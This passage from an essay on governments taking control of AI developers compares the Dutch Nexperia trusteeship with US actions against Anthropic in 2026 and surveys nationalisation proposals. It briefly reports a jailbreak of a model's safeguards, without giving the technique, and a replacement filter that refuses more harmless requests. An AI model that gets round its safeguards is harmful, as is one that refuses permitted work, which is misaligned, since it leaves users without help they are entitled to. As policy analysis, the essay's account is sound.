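- It may not obstruct Nexperia's financing, licensing or partnerships, or use a Dongguan ruling of 2 November to block the sale of assets.
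- It has to let the court-appointed officials approach investors, and may not talk to those investors without the officials' consent.
- Most violations cost €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total.

The maximum fine is roughly a sixth of the damages Nexperia claims, so Wingtech might decide to pay it rather than comply. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Its shares had already lost more than 70% of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

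The officials now want to find out whether investors would take a majority or a minority stake. They deny any plan to expropriate Wingtech or divide Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority stake in the rest. Nexperia is already divided in practice. By the officials' own account, Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them.

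On paper, whoever controlled the Dutch company also controlled its subsidiaries in China, but managers in Dongguan stopped following instructions, with support from Chinese authorities. A trustee at an AI developer could expect the same refusal from a foreign office whose host government wanted the model.

An AI developer would probably split faster than Nexperia. Nexperia's plant in Dongguan needed European wafers, and its European factories needed somewhere to finish their chips, so each side had a reason to negotiate. An overseas office of an AI developer that had a copy of the weights would need only computers to run the model. The Dutch intervention has kept Nexperia's head office, European factories and patents out of Wingtech's control. That is a partial success for a government that wanted to keep an industry, but an equivalent result would be close to failure for one that wanted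 to stop a model from running anywhere.

### What the US government demanded of Anthropic

The United States has far more of an AI developer within its borders than Germany or the Netherlands would. In 2026 its government twice used strong powers against Anthropic. In February it wanted the company to permit more uses of its models, and in June it wanted fewer people to have access to them.

In the February dispute, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic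 to provide its services without the restrictions. The 1950 Act lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence.

The government does not appear to have used the Defense Production Act. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Although the government called the company a danger, both announcements let the Pentagon keep using its technology for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful in that time.

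The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and should have given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The judge noted a Pentagon official's 4 March message telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

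On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute by two to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after making the designation. The dissenting judge thought the statute covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

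On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

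The California judge stressed that Anthropic cannot access or change a Claude model after delivery. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Both points seem right, so a trustee at such a company would control the next model but have little control over copies customers already have.

Of these cases, the June order came closest to making an AI developer stop. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent a letter on 12 June ordering the company to suspend access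 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown as complete the next day. The government relied on the company to obey, without taking over voting rights or replacing any manager. It could expect obedience because Anthropic's headquarters, managers and much of its business are in the United States.

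The legal basis was less solid. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security noted. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's executive power blog called it odd that the Commerce Department had justified an order covering all foreigners with a rule on military-intelligence uses by a few countries. The essay also said an exception in the export rules might plausibly give Anthropic a way out. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. His assessment carries some weight because he is a law professor who had filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the Pentagon case.

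On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to what the Commerce Secretary called "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with tests, and computing power for government research.

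The order, as Anthropic described it, covered access to two finished models. It did not require the company to stop training new ones, although the ban on foreign employees may have slowed some teams. The order shows that a state can use a prohibition to cut off customers' access to a model within about a day if it has jurisdiction over the company that runs it.

### Proposals to nationalise AI developers

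Most writers on state control of AI developers had the United States in mind, and many expected the state to build advanced AI rather than stop it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would run some kind of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. In Aschenbrenner's view, a start-up cannot protect such a technology from foreign spies or decide alone how to use it. The project need not involve formal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with big arms manufacturers.

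In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The proposed programme's stated aim was to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.

In *Soft Nationalization*, also from 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis thought a complete takeover unlikely. They expected the government to gain control step by step, through means such as security rules, contracts and oversight of research. The events of 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. Anthropic's owners kept their shares, but the government decided for 18 days who could use the company's best models, and gained earlier access to future ones.

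A few proposals would use public control to hold AI back. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member states banning all other development. This would deal with copies and parent companies abroad better than any national trusteeship could. But it would need agreement among governments that cannot agree on who runs Nexperia, a maker of simple car chips.

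In late 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tentatively argued against merging Western countries' AI efforts into one project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that rivals would not stand by while one state tried to gain a decisive lead, and might sabotage the project.

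### Whether a government in control would stop

Much evidence supports the fear that a government would keep the models running, or speed them up. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting that ended with an ultimatum. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials discussed cooperating with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. A government that has such uses for a model will find it hard to switch the model off.

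State control could also add resources. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an American national project could carry out a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by the end of 2027, if it pooled the country's chips and spent on the scale of the Apollo programme. Private companies might reach that size later, but they have to raise the money and compete with one another for the chips.

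One argument for government control is that it would reduce the pressure of competition. Suppose three American developers are each a month apart, and the best foreign competitor is six months behind the leader. The leading company can delay at most a month for extra safety tests before a domestic rival overtakes it. A government in charge of all three could take nearly six months for those tests. It also would not need revenue from the next model to repay investors, and it could impose better security against theft.

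This works only if the government uses its lead to proceed more cautiously. Aschenbrenner expected a state project to do so at the critical point, but the foreign competitor might respond to the merger by working faster or stealing the weights. Hadshar and Davidson found it unclear whether a single project would make the race better or worse, since it could end the rivalry between Western companies but intensify the one with China. The outcome probably depends on whether officials worry more about an accident with their own model or about a rival having a better one. In wartime or close to it, they will usually worry more about the rival.

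The June order is the best evidence that a government can put caution ahead of its own interest in a technology. Officials took a leading American model away from hundreds of millions of users because of a flaw its developer considered minor. But they were regulating another company's product. As trustees of Anthropic, they would have had to judge safeguards they had approved themselves and answer for shutting down a service their own agencies wanted to use.
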